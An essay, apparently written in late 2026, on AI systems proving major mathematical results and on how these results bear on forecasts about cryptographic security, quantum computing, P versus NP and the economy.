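The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how unevenly prime numbers can be distributed. If every number x had a 1 in ln(x) chance of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes below a million. There are actually 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 129. The hypothesis says that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to, which is 1,000 for a million. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, 17 million lines long and written in Lean, that he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model.

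The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, and that dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) adds that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof, but that the Riemann proof overshadowed it.

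On November 23, Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The problem compares two formulas for square grids of numbers. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large grid quickly. The companies proved that calculating the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs came with Lean code.

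On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. An internal Anthropic model constructed a transformation that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

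Lean checks the steps of a proof, but people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they meant. Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch stresses this in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), and he expects people to find some bugs in Lean. But Aaronson wrote on November 20 that researchers had needed to retract several AI results that lacked Lean certificates, and none that had one.

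### Whether the jump was foreseeable

The evidence from 2025 was mixed. That September, Aaronson said GPT-5 could help him when he was stuck on a proof but almost certainly couldn't write a correct research paper by itself (quoted in Willison, 2025). A month later, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had only found existing solutions, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts, so it was sensible to remain skeptical.

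The signs became much stronger in 2026:

- **February.** OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems, in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).
- **May.** An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Experts in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* noted that its tools weren't new, and that a proof would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample.
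- **July.** GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was releasing to the public, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem more than fifty years old. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI had only needed to tell the model not to give up.
- **August.** OpenAI announced results on ten more long-standing problems in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

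After the May result, Fortnow still saw a "huge chasm" between Erdős's problems and the Millennium problems, as he wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 10, 2026). OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes less than three months later. He had argued, reasonably, that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which people had tried AI and made no progress. In August, OpenAI's Noam Brown confirmed that the company had failed on other major problems and had solved no Millennium problems "yet". But he said it hadn't spent much on each one, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

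By August, a well-informed forecaster should probably have given AI a good chance of solving a Millennium problem within a few years. Hardly anyone could have predicted that it would happen in September, because OpenAI had only started training the model that solved Navier–Stokes on August 28, and outsiders had no way to know what it could do.

Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves some credit, but how much depends partly on his other forecasts, because plenty of prominent people make bold predictions about AI and a few will be right by luck.

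Gasarch is unusually frank about the role of luck in his forecasts for the unique games conjecture. In 2006 he wrongly expected a proof by 2011. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which turned out to be right, but by January 2026 he had moved the date to between 2036 and 2046. The proof arrived that autumn, through a kind of AI that barely existed in 2016.

The forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis are harder to excuse. On Metaculus the expected date was in the 2040s as late as July and around 2035 just before the proof appeared, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. By then forecasters had had ten weeks to react to Navier–Stokes and six to react to the October results. AI had also proved a weaker result. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function, which all lie in a strip of width 1, sit exactly on the line down its middle. AI had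 shown that none is more than 3/8 from that line, while the best previous fixed limit was 1/2, the edge of the strip. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that this weaker result already had most of the consequences for number theory. When asked the night before the announcement whether a full proof was still several years away, he replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

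Two facts partly excuse the Metaculus forecast. Many Metaculus forecasters don't keep their answers up to date, so the real expectation was probably earlier than 2035. In September, OpenAI had also tried its new model on every open Millennium problem and solved only one, which could have suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was out of reach. But the failure on the other problems was weak evidence, because OpenAI moved its agents off them as soon as Navier–Stokes looked promising.

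Claude did worse than the Metaculus forecasters. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave the hypothesis a 0.05 percent chance of being settled within 40 days and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. A median nine years away, with the same chance of a proof every day, implies a chance of about 0.8 percent over 40 days. Claude needed a strong reason to go so much lower, and it had none. It also overlooked that being asked the question was some evidence that the hypothesis might soon be settled.

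The objection that surprising results are selected after the fact is weaker here than it was for earlier surprises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that over three decades people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

### Why security lifetimes are forecasts about mathematics

A government that encrypts a file to keep it secret until 2056 is relying on a forecast of thirty years of progress in both mathematics and computing. Cryptographers choose a key length by estimating how many steps the best known attack would take, then adding a margin. Nobody has proved that a better attack doesn't exist. A proof that any public-key encryption scheme is secure would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still unproved.

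Cryptographers rely on experience in place of a proof, trusting a system more if experts have attacked it for years and failed. This is a sensible use of a base rate as long as future attackers resemble past ones. AI that can do years of expert work in days breaks that assumption, because a system's long survival shows only that people haven't found a weakness in it.

The clearest case is HAWK, a candidate for a U.S. standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. It had survived two years of expert review. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that a model called Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored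 With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. No one had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no data.

Halving a key's strength cuts the work of breaking it by far more than half, because key strength is an exponent. If a key is designed to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break, ten thousand processors, each doing a billion steps a second, would need about a billion billion years. If an attack reduces this to 2⁶⁴ steps, the same processors need about three weeks. Forecasts based on faster computers would not have predicted a drop that large within a few decades.

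### The quantum algorithm for lattices

Most of the encryption that governments recommend in place of RSA relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location is easy on graph paper but seems extremely hard in that many dimensions. Designers prefer structured lattices because their repeating pattern allows much shorter keys, but the pattern might also help an attacker.

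On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results that an internal Claude model had found. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems, as The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The proofs are machine-checked in Lean.

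Quasi-polynomial growth lies between the slow growth that makes a problem easy and the exponential growth that cryptographers want. The table shows a simple example of each. The real algorithm has different exponents and much larger constants.

| Size of the problem, n | Polynomial, n³ | Quasi-polynomial, n^(log₂ n) | Exponential, 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ steps | 2¹⁰⁰ steps | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps |
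| 2,048 | 2³³ steps | 2¹²¹ steps | 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps |

An attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps is still impractical, so a system can remain secure against a quasi-polynomial algorithm for now. The bottom row shows the longer-term problem. Doubling the size of the problem used to square the attacker's work, but against a quasi-polynomial attack it adds only 21 to the exponent, so a slightly longer key no longer provides a huge safety margin.

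Writing in *Now It Can Be Told* hours before the papers came out, Aaronson (2026) assumed from a leaked title that the algorithm undermined the two main families of structured-lattice problems. He still saw no imminent danger, because the attack needs a quantum computer, its constants make it impractical even on a machine that could run Shor's algorithm, and systems in use today combine lattice encryption with an older method. However, the older method is usually elliptic-curve encryption, which a quantum computer able to run the lattice attack could also break.

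The specialists who assessed the published work were more reassuring. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main U.S. standards for exchanging keys and signing messages. The panel expects the attack to improve and advises organizations to keep moving to the new encryption. On December 3, NIST said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Because NIST chose those standards, the panel's similar finding is useful support.

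Aaronson would prefer unstructured lattices, which apparently remain unbroken. He remembers asking in 2022 why anyone would "dance on the ledge" to save on key size, and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him. The autumn results make his question seem more reasonable, although ML-KEM and ML-DSA have not been broken.

### Published results, official hints and rumors

HAWK and the lattice algorithm are published, so anyone can examine them. On December 2, U.S. agencies reported discoveries about encryption now in use, but the details are still secret. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries are separate from the lattice work, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

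On November 25, a week before the official statement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he was virtually certain that AI companies were holding back major results about encryption. He was much less confident in any specific rumor, because details may have changed as people passed them on. Five days later he repeated that he had no specific information about an imminent danger. Officials have since confirmed the general claim, but that doesn't make rumors about particular systems more reliable.

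OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes began with a rumor of the same kind. On September 1, its researchers heard that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Nobody had, but Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, so the rumor exaggerated real progress. A forecaster who hears that "RSA is broken" might reasonably raise the chance that something has happened to encryption much more than the chance of that exact claim.

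### Two forecasts that moved separately

Forecasting when a code-breaking quantum computer will arrive is separate from forecasting how secure the encryption designed to withstand it will be. The lattice algorithm lowers confidence in the encryption, but it is no reason to expect the computer sooner, because it doesn't improve qubits or reduce the number that Shor's algorithm needs.

The example below uses invented numbers to show how the forecasts combine. It starts with a 50 percent chance that the machine exists by 2040 and a 5 percent chance that such a machine could also break the replacement encryption.

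| News | Machine exists by 2040 | Machine can break the replacement | Risk to a message under RSA | Risk to a message under the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| A better lattice attack | 50% | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| A version of Shor's algorithm that needs fewer qubits | 60% | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Both | 60% | 15% | 60% | 9% |

A better lattice attack triples the risk to a message encrypted with the replacement, but the message is still far safer than it would be under RSA, so the panel could expect stronger attacks and still tell people to switch. The last row may be too low because it was calculated as if the two chances were unrelated. AI good enough to make Shor's algorithm more efficient would probably also be good at attacking lattices.

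People easily confuse these forecasts. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The conjecture rules out a certain kind of quantum speedup that few specialists had expected to exist. A computer science professor told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, replied that the proof doesn't affect Shor's algorithm or how engineers build quantum computers.

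### What experts now expect for P versus NP

The P versus NP problem is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible one. Most specialists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no quick method exists.

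Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP hardly changed. It fell from 97 to 95 percent after AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard one central NP problem is, and rose to 96 after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. His view of when someone will prove P ≠ NP changed far more. On November 24 he said he had no idea whether a proof would come tomorrow, next month or in a year. The next day he wrote that, for the first time, he felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off.

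A result about multiplying grids of numbers moved Aaronson. OpenAI had proved that the number of steps must grow at least roughly as fast as the 9/4 power of the grid's width. Such a limit is difficult to prove because it must hold for every possible method, and Aaronson had never expected any limit above the square of the width to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

Fortnow saw most of the same results and kept his forecast about P versus NP. In June he had said there would be no proof in his lifetime, by a human or a machine. In November, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he gave up predicting what AI would prove next, except for P versus NP. On December 3, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he repeated that he didn't expect to see a proof.

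The two disagree about how much we can learn from VP ≠ VNP. That result covers only methods that add and multiply. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such methods may be much weaker than ordinary computer programs. We can test whether a formula of this kind always gives zero by plugging in random numbers. The matching question for logical formulas, whether any input makes one true, is as hard as any problem in NP. Proving a limit on methods that only add and multiply therefore doesn't give us a way to prove limits on all programs.

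Fortnow also says that a proof would have to rule out infinitely many possible algorithms. This argument is weaker, as a commenter on his June post pointed out, because Alan Turing did that in 1936 when he proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Fortnow's better reason is that mathematicians have shown that Turing's approach can't settle P versus NP without new ideas.

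Another commenter asked how Fortnow could be so sure, if AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months. The objection is strong, because Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding his proofs for him within five years, and the chasm he described lasted only one summer. His technical reasons justify expecting P versus NP to take longer than other problems, but they don't justify near certainty about several decades of improving AI. Aaronson's "not far" is too vague to score, because it gives neither a date nor a probability.

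In June, Fortnow suggested easier targets, such as proving that SAT, the problem about logical formulas, can't be solved in a number of steps that grows as the square of the formula's length. He predicted that people would fail at those too. A proof of one would be good evidence that he is also too pessimistic about the main problem.

Traders moved further than either of them. According to Mowshowitz, a real-money market's probability that someone will settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent in about a week. He thinks traders overreacted, but that 5 percent had been too low. The market gave a 16 percent chance of a solution in the last 37 days of 2026. Together, these prices imply that a solution was about three times as likely on any given day in those weeks as on a day in 2027. That is hard to justify unless traders suspected that a company already had a proof.

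### Forecasts that barely moved

The economy gave forecasters much less reason to change their minds. In March 2025, Todd predicted that most of the economy would continue "pretty much as normal for a while", and in October 2026 he still saw no large effects on GDP or employment.

New theorems aren't direct evidence against that forecast. The Navier–Stokes result has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules and can't reach infinite speed. The ability behind the proofs could matter much more, but companies would first have to apply it to problems that people pay to solve. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 and someone who doesn't expect it until 2050 would both have predicted ordinary GDP figures for autumn 2026, so we can't use those figures to judge who is right.

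It is too early to say whether quantum specialists have changed their dates. Mosca and Piani's latest survey is from 2025, before any of these results.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

Proofs are unusually quick to check. Dozens of people checked 17 million lines about the Riemann hypothesis in roughly a day. This speed lets AI companies tolerate many failures. OpenAI could try thousands of problems, fail on more than nine in ten, and still publish 372 results. A hardware team that also succeeded once in ten attempts, but spent six months making and testing a chip each time, would need five years on average for one success.

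Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can conclusively test, including improving AI itself. If he is right, the proofs are a reason to forecast earlier dates for software and AI research, but a much weaker reason to do so for drugs or quantum hardware. Even software is harder to check than a proof, since a program can pass every test and still fail when people use it.

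The forecasts are also hard to compare with what happened, because people had a large part in some of the results. The AI Impacts surveys asked about AI that solves a famous problem without further human input, but OpenAI's staff moved agents between problems and passed useful ideas from one group to another. Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right setting before it overtook him. A strict judge might not count either result.

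These results are also close to a single surprise, because nearly all of them came from models built by OpenAI and Anthropic within a few months, and the companies may have used similar training methods. Some of the reactions are only days old. Aaronson wrote his about matrix multiplication the morning after he read the result, and the market on P versus NP could easily fall back if a few months pass without a proof.
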